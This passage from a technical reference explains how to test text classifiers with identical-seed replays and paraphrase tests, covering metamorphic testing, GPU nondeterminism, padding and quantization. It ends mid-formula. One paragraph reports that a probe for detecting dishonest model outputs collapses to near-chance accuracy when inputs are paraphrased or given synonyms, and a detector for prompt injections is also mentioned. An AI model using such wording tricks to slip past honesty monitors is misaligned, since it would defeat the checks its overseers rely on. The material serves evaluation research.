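# Testing whether a text classifier relies on surface wording: identical-seed replays and paraphrase tests

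## What a replay and a paraphrase test each show

A text classifier assigns each text a label from a fixed list. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and online platforms use them to find abusive posts. Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of texts in a test collection that it labels correctly. High accuracy doesn't show how the classifier chose those labels. In most collections, certain words tend to go with certain labels. A classifier that has learned only those associations can score well without using the texts' meaning, but it fails when people say the same thing in other words.

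Two easy checks help expose a classifier that relies on surface wording. An identical-seed replay reruns the classifier on the same text with the same settings and seed (the number that starts the random-number generator) and compares the outputs. A paraphrase test changes the text's surface wording, meaning its words, word order and layout, while keeping its correct label, and compares the new output with the old one. A flip is a change of label between two runs or two wordings.

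### Scores, thresholds and kinds of classifier

A hypothetical shop uses a classifier to flag refund requests. The classifier computes a score, the estimated probability that the customer wants a refund, and then applies a threshold to turn the score into a label. With a threshold of 0.5, a message scoring 0.62 is flagged and one scoring 0.41 is not. Some classifiers need two thresholds. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) counted a sentence as neutral when its probability of being positive was between one third and two thirds.

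The margin is the difference between the probabilities of the top class and the runner-up. For the message at 0.62, it is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. A small margin usually means that a small disturbance can flip the label, but only if the threshold is where the two classes are equally probable. If the shop flags only messages at 0.8 or above, a message at 0.79 has a large margin of 0.58, but an increase of 0.01 would flip its label.

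The shop could build its classifier in several ways. A trained encoder is a neural network, trained on labelled examples, that converts a text into a list of numbers and then into a probability for each label. A prompted language model is a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots, that receives the message with an instruction and writes the label as its reply. Its software may draw the reply at random from the probabilities the model computes, in which case the seed can affect the reply. A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text.

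### Separating noise from wording

Suppose the shop's classifier simply flags any message that contains the word "refund". It flags "I'd like a refund for the kettle" on every run and never flags "I want my money back for the kettle". The word "refund" is a lexically shallow signal, a cue in individual words or short phrases that predicts the label without any understanding of the text. One good paraphrase can reveal that the classifier depends on this word, but a replay can't because it gives the same result every time.

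Classifiers much more complex than a keyword rule can fail in the same way. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a probe that uses a single "honesty direction" in a model's activations. It measured the probe's AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUC was at least 0.9997 on the original questions. On paraphrased questions it fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 in all five model architectures, and replacing words with synonyms was enough to cause the drop.

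The replay is needed because some classifiers change their label for an unchanged text. For those classifiers, a different label on a paraphrase proves little, since the label might have changed anyway. Replay noise is how often labels differ, or how much scores differ, between replays of an unchanged text. Only variation beyond that noise can count as an effect of rewording. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares this reasoning to calibrating a ruler by measuring one object twice before claiming that two objects differ in length. The noise in that paper came from retraining a model with different seeds. A replay excludes this source of noise because it holds the trained model fixed, but the same reasoning applies.

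In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models that score a robot's progress on a task from 1 to 5, given images of the attempt and a written goal. Although these are not text classifiers, the researchers could run a paraphrase test by rewording the goal and keeping the images the same. For 300 pairs of attempt and goal, they also sent each model the identical request ten times. Averaged over seven models, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.09 across repeated requests and 0.52 across paraphrases, so most of the instability came from the wording. The comparison probably understates the gap, because the hosted models sampled their answers at random without a fixed seed. One model, RoboReward-8B, ran on the researchers' own machines without random sampling, and it was still sensitive to wording, with a standard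 deviation of 0.00 across repeats and 0.18 across paraphrases.

Fixing the seed helps isolate the effect of wording, but it hides how much a classifier's answers vary between runs. Suppose a prompted language model gives "yes, a refund request" a probability of 0.62 for the original message and 0.58 for a paraphrase, and the software answers yes whenever a random number between 0 and 1 falls below that probability. Under a shared seed, both texts use the same random number, so the labels differ only if it falls between 0.58 and 0.62, which happens for 4% of seeds. Under fresh seeds, two runs of the *original* would disagree 2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 47% of the time. An identical-seed replay can therefore match perfectly even when users who submit the same message twice would get different answers almost half the time.

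*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) defines a "Non-Determinism Rate" as the fraction of paraphrase sets (an original text with its rewordings) in which the model produces at least two distinct labels. The name can mislead, because a fully deterministic model, which always gives the same label to the same wording, could still have a very high rate. Label changes between identical replays and label changes between paraphrases need separate names because they have different causes.

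Together, the two checks have four possible outcomes. In the table, "invariant" means labels differ between wordings no more often than between replays.

| Replays of an unchanged text | Paraphrases | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Invariant | The label does not depend on the differences between the wordings tried. It may still be the wrong label. |
| Repeat | Not invariant | The rewording changed the label. If the paraphrases keep the correct label, the classifier is wrong on at least one wording. |
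| Do not repeat | Invariant | No effect of wording stands out from the noise. A small one may be hiding in it. |
| Do not repeat | Not invariant | Wording accounts for the excess over replay noise. Any single flip may still be noise until both texts have had several runs. |

The keyword rule belongs in the second row only if the test includes a paraphrase without the word "refund". If the test uses only "Please refund me" and "Could I have a refund?", the rule falls in the first row, because both contain that word.

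### The classifier that always gives the same label

A classifier that never flags any message is useless, worse even than the keyword rule, yet it gets the best possible result on both checks. Its replays are identical, and paraphrasing a message never changes the label.

Any report of results must therefore include accuracy alongside the two checks, but accuracy is sometimes too coarse to reveal a useless classifier. If 30 of the shop's 1,000 messages ask for a refund, the classifier that never flags anything is right about the other 970 and has an accuracy of 97%. Its failure shows in the share of actual refund requests that it flags, which is zero.

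A milder version of that extreme, artificial case appears in real measurements. Jeung and colleagues report both error and flip rate, the share of original-paraphrase pairs whose predicted labels (failure or success) differ. For paraphrases that only swapped in synonyms, the flip rate was 1.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. Choosing by flip rate alone would favor Claude, even though its average scores differed from the human ones by 1.00 on the five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for Gemini.

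The objection also applies to attempts at lowering the flip rate, because a model can become steadier by making less use of its input. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, reports that switching off one internal feature of a model cut the flip rate on chest X-ray questions from 15.6% to 10.8%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points. The study also measured the model's sensitivity to a swapped image, which rose slightly, from 30.8% to 32.4%. This suggests that the model had not started to neglect the X-ray.

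A more direct remedy is to pair every test that scores stay the same under paraphrase with a test that they change when the meaning does. *GENIE* (2026), which presents a measure of how novel a text is, reports both. Its scores stayed statistically equivalent under paraphrase but changed when the researchers altered features such as the plot or setting. A scorer that always returned the same number would pass the first test and fail the second. For the shop, the second test would use contrast pairs, which are two texts with nearly the same words but different correct labels, such as "I want a refund" and "I don't want a refund".

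### Testing without knowing the right answer

The paraphrase test has its roots in software engineering. Testers of ordinary programs often lack what they call an oracle, a means of deciding whether an output is correct. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a way round the difficulty. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network nobody can easily confirm that the path is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the distance from *x* to *y* must equal the distance from *y* to *x*. The tester swaps the two points and runs the program again, and if the distances differ, the program has a fault, although nobody ever learned the true distance. (A program that returned zero for every pair of points would pass the swap. The constant-classifier objection is no peculiarity of text.)

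The technique took its name from that report, and testers call the required relation between outputs a metamorphic relation. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a sentiment classifier *f* and the sentences "The movie is good" (*x*₁) and "The movie is excellent" (*x*₂). The classifier must give both the same label, *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂), which testers can check without knowing the correct label for either. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) states the general relation that if *x*₂ is a paraphrase of *x*₁, then *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂).

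The replay is the same kind of test, with an unchanged text in place of the paraphrase. Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier work, including one from fake-news detection listed as "No transformation", with equal outputs expected. Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023), in *METAL*, had already included both checks in one framework for prompted language models, under the headings of non-determinism and robustness. CheckList, the testing method of Ribeiro and colleagues, includes invariance tests based on the same principle.

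Because the paraphrase test compares two outputs with each other rather than with a correct label, it can run on unlabelled text, such as the shop's messages from last month. Someone must still confirm that each paraphrase has the same correct label as its original, but that is often easier than deciding what the label is. The result also gives a minimum error rate. If two texts share a correct label and the classifier labels them differently, at least one of its labels is wrong. If 80 of 1,000 separate pairs flip, at least 80 of the 2,000 labels are wrong, an error rate of at least 4%, whether noise or wording caused the flips. The test doesn't give a maximum error rate, since zero flips are compatible with any error rate.

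Cho and colleagues could measure how often such a test misses wrong answers, because they ran their relations on datasets that had labels. In about 27% of all test groups (an original input with its altered version or versions), the relation held although the model's answer to the original was wrong. That average includes tasks with free-form answers, which are hard to mark, but the share was still 23% in natural language inference, where the model picks one of three labels for whether one sentence follows from another. The unlabelled test also had an advantage, since in about 11% of all groups it reported a failure where the original answer was correct and an ordinary check of that answer would have found nothing.

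A paraphrase test assumes that the paraphrase keeps the label, and a flipped prediction cannot show by itself whether it did. Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022), in *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, write this requirement as *p*(*a*) = *p*(*t*(*a*)), where *t* rewords the text *a* and *p* gives a property such as sentiment. They trust the classifier and use the equation to test the rewording tool, which is the reverse of a paraphrase test. After automatic paraphrasing of a set of tweets, their classifier found far fewer hateful ones, and they concluded that paraphrasing reduces hatefulness. In one example the tool had dropped the word "Savage" from a hostile sentence about Indians, so some of the hatefulness had gone. But the count could also fall because the classifier relies on particular words, and people would have to compare the tweets with their paraphrases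 to tell which explanation is right.

Zheng and colleagues warn that a violated relation may reflect ordinary random variation, and they recommend repeated runs. Cho and colleagues took 99,099 groups that had failed once and ran each nine more times. The relation failed on all ten runs in 28% of the groups and on six or more runs in 62%. Cho and colleagues conclude that inconsistency between runs is not a major concern. That seems fair for finding faults, but it is too generous for attributing failures to the wording. About 38% of the groups failed in half of the runs or fewer, and re-running the whole group does not show how often the classifier would have given different outputs for the unchanged text.

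## Running an identical-seed replay

An identical-seed replay of the shop's refund classifier has five steps.

1. Freeze the model, the messages, the preprocessing and the prompt. Keep a copy of the trained model and of the exact text that reaches it, after any step that trims spaces or cuts long messages short.
2. Record the settings: the seed, the threshold, the software versions, the hardware, the numerical precision (how many bits the machine uses for each number), the batch size (how many messages it processes together) and the padding (filler that brings the messages in a batch to the same length).
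3. Run every message and store the complete output along with the score and the label.
4. Restart the program, reset the seed and run the same messages in the same order.
5. Compare the raw outputs, the scores and the labels separately.

The restart keeps the software from returning answers it stored during the first run. The order of the messages matters if the classifier samples its replies at random and the program sets the seed only once, at the start. Each message then uses the next random numbers in the sequence, so dropping one message changes the draws for all the later ones. Giving each message its own recorded seed avoids this problem. The record should also include batch size and padding, because a text's score can depend slightly on the other texts in its batch.

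The three comparisons in step 5 can give different results. With a cutoff of 0.5, a score change from 0.620 to 0.619 doesn't change the label, but a change from 0.500 to 0.499 does. A prompted model may write "Yes" on one run and "Yes, a refund request" on the next, but the label stays the same if the program that reads the raw replies accepts both as "Yes".

Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use the strictest comparison in *GATE AI*, which evaluates a detector for prompt injections (texts that smuggle instructions into a language model's input). One of their checks, a "determinism replay", tests whether two runs with the same seed produce probabilities that match to the last byte. This catches any change but doesn't show whether the change matters. For that, a tester also needs the largest score difference between the runs. If it is 0.002, only messages that score within 0.002 of the threshold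 could be classified differently.

### Four kinds of repetition

People use words like "rerun" and "reproduce" for four different procedures, and agreement means something different in each.

| What the tester does | What can differ between runs | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads stored outputs | Only later steps, such as applying a threshold or computing an average | The analysis repeats. The model has not run again. |
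| Reruns a frozen model | The numerical calculation and the conditions on the server | The model's outputs repeat under those conditions. |
| Retrains with the same seed | The numerical calculation during training as well | The training procedure produces the same model again. |
| Retrains with different seeds | The starting weights and the order of the training examples | The result belongs to the training method and not to one lucky model. |

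In this reference, an identical-seed replay is the procedure in the second row. The others are easy to mistake for it. Goehausen and Sousa's pipeline follows good audit practice by saving intermediate results to files, so that later calculations can start from them instead of repeating earlier work that may have drifted. The probabilities in their determinism replay come from cross-validation, in which a model scores only texts that it did not see in training. A second run that starts from the beginning retrains those models with the same seed, but one that starts from saved probabilities only rereads them, which guarantees a perfect match. A report of a replay should therefore state where the second run began.

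### What the seed controls

A seed fixes a sequence of pseudo-random numbers, and therefore every step that depends on them. During training, those steps usually include choosing the starting weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and shuffling the examples. When a prompted language model writes a reply, the software uses the sequence to pick each token (a word or piece of a word). A trained encoder normally uses no random numbers, so the seed has no effect on its replay. A tester can check this by changing the seed. If the outputs stay exactly the same, the seed probably has no effect on that run.

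In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe the limits of a seed in systems built on language models. The output is fully determined when the model, the input, the method of picking tokens, the random-number state and the numerical environment are all fixed. A seed fixes only the random-number state. It can't stop a database record from changing or ensure that a hosted service processes a request under the same hidden conditions as before. Suppose the shop's software adds the customer's recent orders to the prompt. If a new order arrives before the second run, the model will receive a different text even though the customer's message is the same, so the tester has to save the assembled prompt.

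Published results "over several seeds" need the same scrutiny. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, Kumar (2026) built a classifier from a language model trained to fill in masked words. For each possible label, the classifier compares the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to a question about whether the document expresses that label. Kumar ran it with three seeds and measured micro-F1, a score out of 100 that penalizes both missed labels and wrongly assigned ones. The standard deviation across seeds was 0.00 on Reddit comments labelled with emotions and on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On Reuters news articles, it was 1.86 with the default question and 2.65 with a question about the article's main topic.

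According to Kumar, the seed only selected the 200 labelled examples that the program used to tune its decision settings, and the model's calculation involved no random draw. The zeros arose because all three selections led to the same settings on two of the datasets. This coincidence was more likely because the thresholds were limited to values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The zeros do not measure replay noise, since no part of the comparison tested whether the same calculation repeats. They also do not rule out sensitivity to wording. On the Reddit comments, asking whether the writer "is feeling" an emotion, instead of whether the comment "expresses" it, raised micro-F1 from 26.6 to 29.5.

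### Matching the conditions of real use

A good first test is to run the classifier twice in a row on an idle machine. The results are most likely to match under these conditions, so a mismatch points to a bug or to a source of randomness that the tester overlooked. But the shop's customers may write at noon on a Monday, when the server groups each message with others that have just arrived. If the deployed system runs at all hours and under varying load, some replays should too, and the tester should record the time and load for each.

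Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found some evidence that the way a model is served affects whether its answers repeat. Through a hosted service, Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all ten runs on only 22% of a set of college mathematics questions. When the researchers ran it on their own processors without the usual speed optimizations, its results were deterministic. They suspect that the service's optimizations, such as batching different requests together, caused the variation, but acknowledge that they could only speculate about machines they did not control.

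The tester can't freeze a hosted model either, because the provider may change it while keeping its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) recounts an early case in which researchers found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. A tester should request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, and regularly rerun a fixed set of messages to detect changes.

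Silent updates can also corrupt the paraphrase test. If the shop runs all its original messages on Monday and all the paraphrases on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like an effect of wording. Mixing originals, paraphrases and replays in random order spreads any such change across all three.

Hosted services differ in the settings they expose. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) summarized the documentation of three providers. OpenAI recommended setting a seed to reduce variation further, Google described its outputs as mostly deterministic, and Anthropic advised sampling several times to check for consistency. None of this guarantees identical replies. Providers revise these pages, so a tester should check the current wording for the exact model in use. Some models offer less control. According to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*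 (2025), GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the software should always pick the most probable token.

### What repeated runs have found

Atil and colleagues ran five language models on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed seed. They counted a question as stable only if all ten runs agreed, and measured this separately for the full text of the reply and for the answer extracted from it. The table gives the percentage of stable questions for two of the tasks when the prompt included a few worked examples. The navigation task, which asks whether a described path ends where it began, comes closest to the shop's classifier because it has only two possible answers.

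| Model | Navigation, same answer | Navigation, same text | College mathematics, same answer | College mathematics, same text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.4 | 46.0 | 89.0 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.6 | 46.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0 | 86.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 98.4 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 84.8 | 50.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-4o's text varied on more than half of the navigation questions, but its answer changed on only one of the 250. Measured stability therefore depends heavily on whether a tester compares the text or the answers. It also depends on the task, since the same model gave a stable answer to only half of the mathematics questions. These models are old, so the percentages are no guide to current ones, but the gap between tasks is a good reason to replay the texts that a classifier will face in use instead of an easier set.

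The paper reports a gap of about 70 percentage points between best-case and worst-case accuracy, both calculated by combining answers from ten runs. The best case counts a question as correct if any run got it right, and the worst case counts it as wrong if any run got it wrong. For Mixtral on college mathematics, this gave 75% and 3%. No two actual runs differed by that much, though their accuracies differed by 5 to 15 points on some tasks.

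Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, also asked each question ten times, but they sampled the answers at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.0. Their results therefore measure the effect of fresh random draws, which an identical-seed replay is designed to exclude. They called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers were the same. On a general-knowledge test at temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B was consistent on 53% of the questions, and the version trained to follow instructions was consistent on 79%. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B was consistent on 98% at that temperature and on 94% at temperature 1.0.

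This variation barely affected overall accuracy. Llama-3-8B was inconsistent on almost half of the questions at temperature 0.3, yet the accuracy of its ten runs had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, because answers that changed from right to wrong roughly cancelled those that changed from wrong to right. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* reports a similar result for GPT-5, which wrote test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. A replay therefore has to compare results text by text, since two runs can have the same accuracy even when many individual labels differ.

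Mixtral-8x7B appears in both multiple-choice studies. Pinhanez and colleagues found it consistent on 98% or 99% of questions at every temperature, but Atil and colleagues often found it the least stable of their five models. The questions differed, and Pinhanez and colleagues used an easier standard, nine matching answers out of ten rather than all ten. Reply length may also have contributed. Pinhanez and colleagues cut most replies off after three tokens, and Atil and colleagues found that longer replies tended to agree less. Asking a prompted classifier for the label alone is an easy precaution, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. At temperature 0.3, Mixtral was consistently wrong on 29% of the questions.

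### When no label changes

Suppose the shop replays 400 messages once each and every label repeats. The true rate of change may still be above zero. Let *p* be the share of all the shop's messages whose label would change in such a replay. If the tester picked the *n* messages at random, the chance of seeing no change among them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the smaller this chance becomes. The usual upper limit is the value of *p* at which it falls to 5%, because any higher rate would have produced at least one change more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

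*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The limit is 0.75% for 400 messages and 7.2% for 40. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. A shop with 10,000 messages a day that saw no changes among 400 could still have about 75 labels a day that would change on a second run. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 messages with no changes.

In this formula, *n* is the number of messages, not runs. Replaying 40 messages ten times each gives 400 comparisons, but the limit stays at 7.2% because repeats of one message are not independent. A message that scores 0.97 will probably keep its label every time, so its tenth replay adds almost no information to the first.

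Repeats are still useful for finding messages whose labels change only occasionally. If a message has a 10% chance of getting an unusual label on each run, two runs will disagree 18% of the time, but ten runs will include a disagreement 65% of the time. With ten runs per message, *p* becomes the share of messages whose label changes at least once in those runs, and testing more messages still tightens the limit.

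The limit applies only to the conditions the tester sampled. If all 400 messages ran on one quiet server on one evening, the tester has only one example of server conditions. A busy Monday could affect many messages at once, and running more messages on the same quiet evening would not reveal it.

### Variation that a perfect replay hides

When a classifier samples its replies, an identical-seed replay does not show the differences that customers see under fresh seeds. The tester can also run each message under several seeds to measure this variation, and report it separately from replay noise.

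A replay uses only one trained model, so variation between training runs is harder to see. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of a classifier based on BERT, a widely used encoder, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They performed similarly on an ordinary test, where their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% and pairs agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

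The researchers then used HANS, a test set that includes sentence pairs for which judging by shared words gives the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, while guessing would give 50%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the better copies as using syntactic features and the worse ones as following a strategy close to a "bag of words", which ignores word order. The worse copies would still pass a replay, as the keyword rule would.

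Some weaknesses did not depend on the seed. When the first sentence was passive, as in "The senators were helped by the managers", and the second was "The senators helped the managers", none of the 100 copies scored above 4%. By retraining with several seeds, a tester can distinguish failures that come with the training method from those that appear in only some of the resulting models.

The amount of variation also depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. After allowing for luck with the particular test sentences, the study estimated the real differences between training runs at 0.21 points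 for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. For the smaller model, the 15% of runs that did best on a separate validation set beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points.

Such figures are not enough on their own, since McCoy and colleagues' copies had nearly equal accuracy but differed greatly in how they used word order. If the shop retrains its classifier every month, each new model needs its own replay and paraphrase test, even if its accuracy has not changed.

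## Finding out why identical inputs gave different outputs

If the two runs of a replay disagree, the tester should first compare the saved prompts to confirm that the inputs were identical. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran the same language models on three types of graphics processor (GPU). One model's prompt template inserted the current date, so runs on either side of midnight used different prompts. As a result, up to 37.6% of the answers appeared to depend on the hardware when none of them did.

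If the prompts match and the software isn't drawing its replies at random, rounding is the next suspect.

### Why the order of a sum matters

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The exact answer is 1,008, so the order of addition changes the size of the error.

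Real machines do the same thing in binary. Full precision, or fp32, uses 32 bits per number and keeps about seven significant decimal digits. The 16-bit format bf16 is popular for language models because it needs half the memory, but it keeps only two or three digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart, so adding the small numbers to 1 one at a time leaves it at 1. Adding them together first gives 0.0043, which is slightly more than half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. In fp32 the two orders agree for these numbers, but the same paper shows that the last bits of 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.2 depend on the order even in fp32.

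### How server load changes the order

A GPU can divide a long sum among its many cores and combine their partial results. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argued against the common explanation that a language model's outputs vary because these cores finish in an unpredictable order. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gives exactly the same bits every time, because the standard routines combine the partial sums in a set order.

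But that order can depend on the batch size. When many messages arrive together, the software can keep every core busy by giving each one whole sums to compute. When only a few arrive, this would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores. For example, it might add 100 numbers as five blocks of 20, then add the five results. Each method gives the same result every time, but the two methods can give different results because they round at different points.

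The shop's server might process a message alone at midnight and with 31 others at noon. If it received exactly the same set of messages again, it would give the same outputs. But a customer who sends one message twice has no control over the other messages, and may get two different scores. A classifier with batch invariance avoids this problem because its output for an input doesn't depend on how many other inputs the machine processes with it.

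Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab replaced the standard routines with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical. This was one prompt on one model, but the result is hard to explain unless batch size caused the differences.

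The fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software handled 1,000 requests in 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved attention routine took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* describes a faster version for SGLang, a program that serves language models. In its hardest test, 50 trials gave 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was 34% with the two faster attention routines. LMSYS still recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

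### What changed the labels of 180 classifiers

These experiments measured long generated texts, and a classifier's label could be much more stable. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) tested this in *Same Text, Different Prediction* by training 180 text classifiers, using four designs, three sizes, five datasets and three training seeds. The datasets covered movie reviews, news topics and emotions. Two of the designs used BERT and two used GPT-2, an early language model that reads from left to right. One of the GPT-2 designs, which they call fully generative, estimates how probable the whole text would be under each label and picks the label that gives the highest probability.

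Kasa and colleagues kept each trained classifier and each text fixed, and changed one serving setting at a time. They excluded 22 classifiers that did little or no better than guessing, to keep stable but useless classifiers out of the results. When they ran replays without changing any setting, the outputs were identical to the last bit on every combination of hardware and software they tested, so they could attribute any difference to the setting they had changed.

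The table shows the flip rates for the remaining 158 classifiers.

| Setting changed | Average flip rate | Highest flip rate in any comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Padded width | 10.3% | 67.1% |
| Numerical precision | 1.6% | 40.4% |
| Move from a full-precision GPU to an 8-bit CPU service | 1.5% | 38.6% |
| Batch size | 0.02% | 5.2% |
| Other texts in the batch, at a fixed width | 0% | 0% |

Changing the batch size flipped labels only in runs at reduced precision. At full precision, changing the batch shape flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and probabilities moved by less than 0.00001. Under bf16, a reduced-precision format, the same kind of change moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points. According to the paper, that prediction was in the group with the widest margins and kept its label, so a tester who compared only labels would have missed the shift. The prediction must have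 had more than two possible labels, because with only two, a shift of more than 50 points always changes which one is ahead.

Most flips under bf16 happened close to a tie. Changing the batch shape flipped 30.6% of predictions with a margin below 0.01, but only 0.18% of those with a margin of 0.25 or more. The classifier's design also mattered. The fully generative one adds up a score for every token in the text, so its rounding errors can accumulate. When Kasa and colleagues cut the same 256 movie reviews to different lengths, the largest change in a raw score under bf16 grew from 0.41 at 32 tokens to 1.53 at 256, and flips rose from two to seven, while full precision produced no flips.

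### Why padding mattered most

Static padding extends every text to the same fixed maximum length, while dynamic padding extends each text only to the length of the longest one in its batch, so the amount of padding depends on the other texts in the batch. Switching between the two changed 35,591 of 176,778 labels (20.1%) from the GPT-2 classifiers and none of the 176,778 labels from the BERT classifiers.

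All these models ignore the padding itself, but padding on the left shifts the real tokens to the right, which changes the model's input if it takes each token's position from its column. GPT-2 has a learned list of numbers for each position and would add the list for position 8 to whatever token is in column 8. A 12-token message occupies columns 8 to 19 when padded to a width of 20, and columns 116 to 127 when padded to a width of 128. Every token then gets different numbers added to it, even though the text is the same. Higher precision can't correct this, because rounding isn't the cause.

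The problem occurs only with both left padding and positions that depend on the column. The BERT classifiers also learned a list of numbers for each position, but their padding was on the right, so the message stayed in columns 0 to 11 at every width. Qwen3, a more recent model, had left padding but uses rotary positions, where the way two tokens affect each other depends on the distance between them. Moving the whole message leaves those distances unchanged, and Qwen3 had no flips in 29,463 comparisons. The 10.3% average partly reflects how many GPT-2 classifiers the study included. It is a poor estimate for a typical new classifier because many current models use rotary positions.

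To confirm the cause, Kasa and colleagues trained GPT-2 classifiers that count positions from the first real token. Changing the padded width flipped none of these classifiers' 25,986 labels. When they made the same classifiers use column positions, 5,769 labels flipped.

Padding can change even confident predictions. Kasa and colleagues looked at predictions where the top raw score (or logit) led the next by at least 4, which for two classes means a probability of 98% or more. Padding flipped 363 of these 120,751 labels. Lower precision and the move to an 8-bit CPU service flipped none in 3.65 million comparisons.

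A programming error can look similar. Some classifiers read their answer from the model's output at one token, and the program may look for that token in a fixed column instead of finding it in the text. In one test of this mistake, moving the padding to the other side changed all 64 labels. Correcting the positions does not fix this error, so a tester has to check for both problems.

Padding can also distort a paraphrase test. A paraphrase is often longer or shorter than its original, which may change the padded width of the whole batch. If the classifier is sensitive to width, the label may flip because of the padding rather than the new words. Running originals and paraphrases at one fixed width and batch size prevents this.

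### When other customers' messages change the score

In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, a message's score can depend on the number of other messages in its batch, but not on their content. When Kasa and colleagues replaced the other texts and kept the batch size and width the same, the outputs were identical to the last bit.

With one form of 8-bit quantization, the other messages in a batch could change how the shop's message was rounded. Quantization saves memory and time by storing each activation as a whole number of steps, usually from −127 to 127. The step size is called the scale, and with a dynamic scale, the software sets it so that the largest value in the batch equals 127 steps. If the largest value is 12.7, the step is 0.1, and an activation of 0.26 in the shop's message rounds to 0.3. If another customer's message in the batch contains a value of 25.4, the step becomes 0.2,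 and the same 0.26 rounds to 0.2.

For the fully generative classifier, replacing the other texts in the batch flipped 2.1% of labels at batch size 8 and 3.6% at batch size 256. BERT had at most one flip in 192 comparisons. With a scale fixed in advance, replacing the other texts had no effect on either classifier. The same pattern appeared on two Android phones, where a dynamic scale let the other texts slightly alter all 64 sets of probabilities, though no label changed.

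Moving a classifier to cheaper hardware often also means quantizing it. When Kasa and colleagues moved their classifiers from a full-precision GPU to an 8-bit CPU service, about 0.3% of labels changed for the standard BERT design and 5.6% for the fully generative one. In smaller tests, switching only the device changed none of 128 labels for either design. This suggests that quantization caused most of the difference.

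### How large a margin protects a label

Whatever the cause of a change, the margin limits which labels it can flip. The size of the change is the total variation distance between the two runs,

TV = ½ × (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …),

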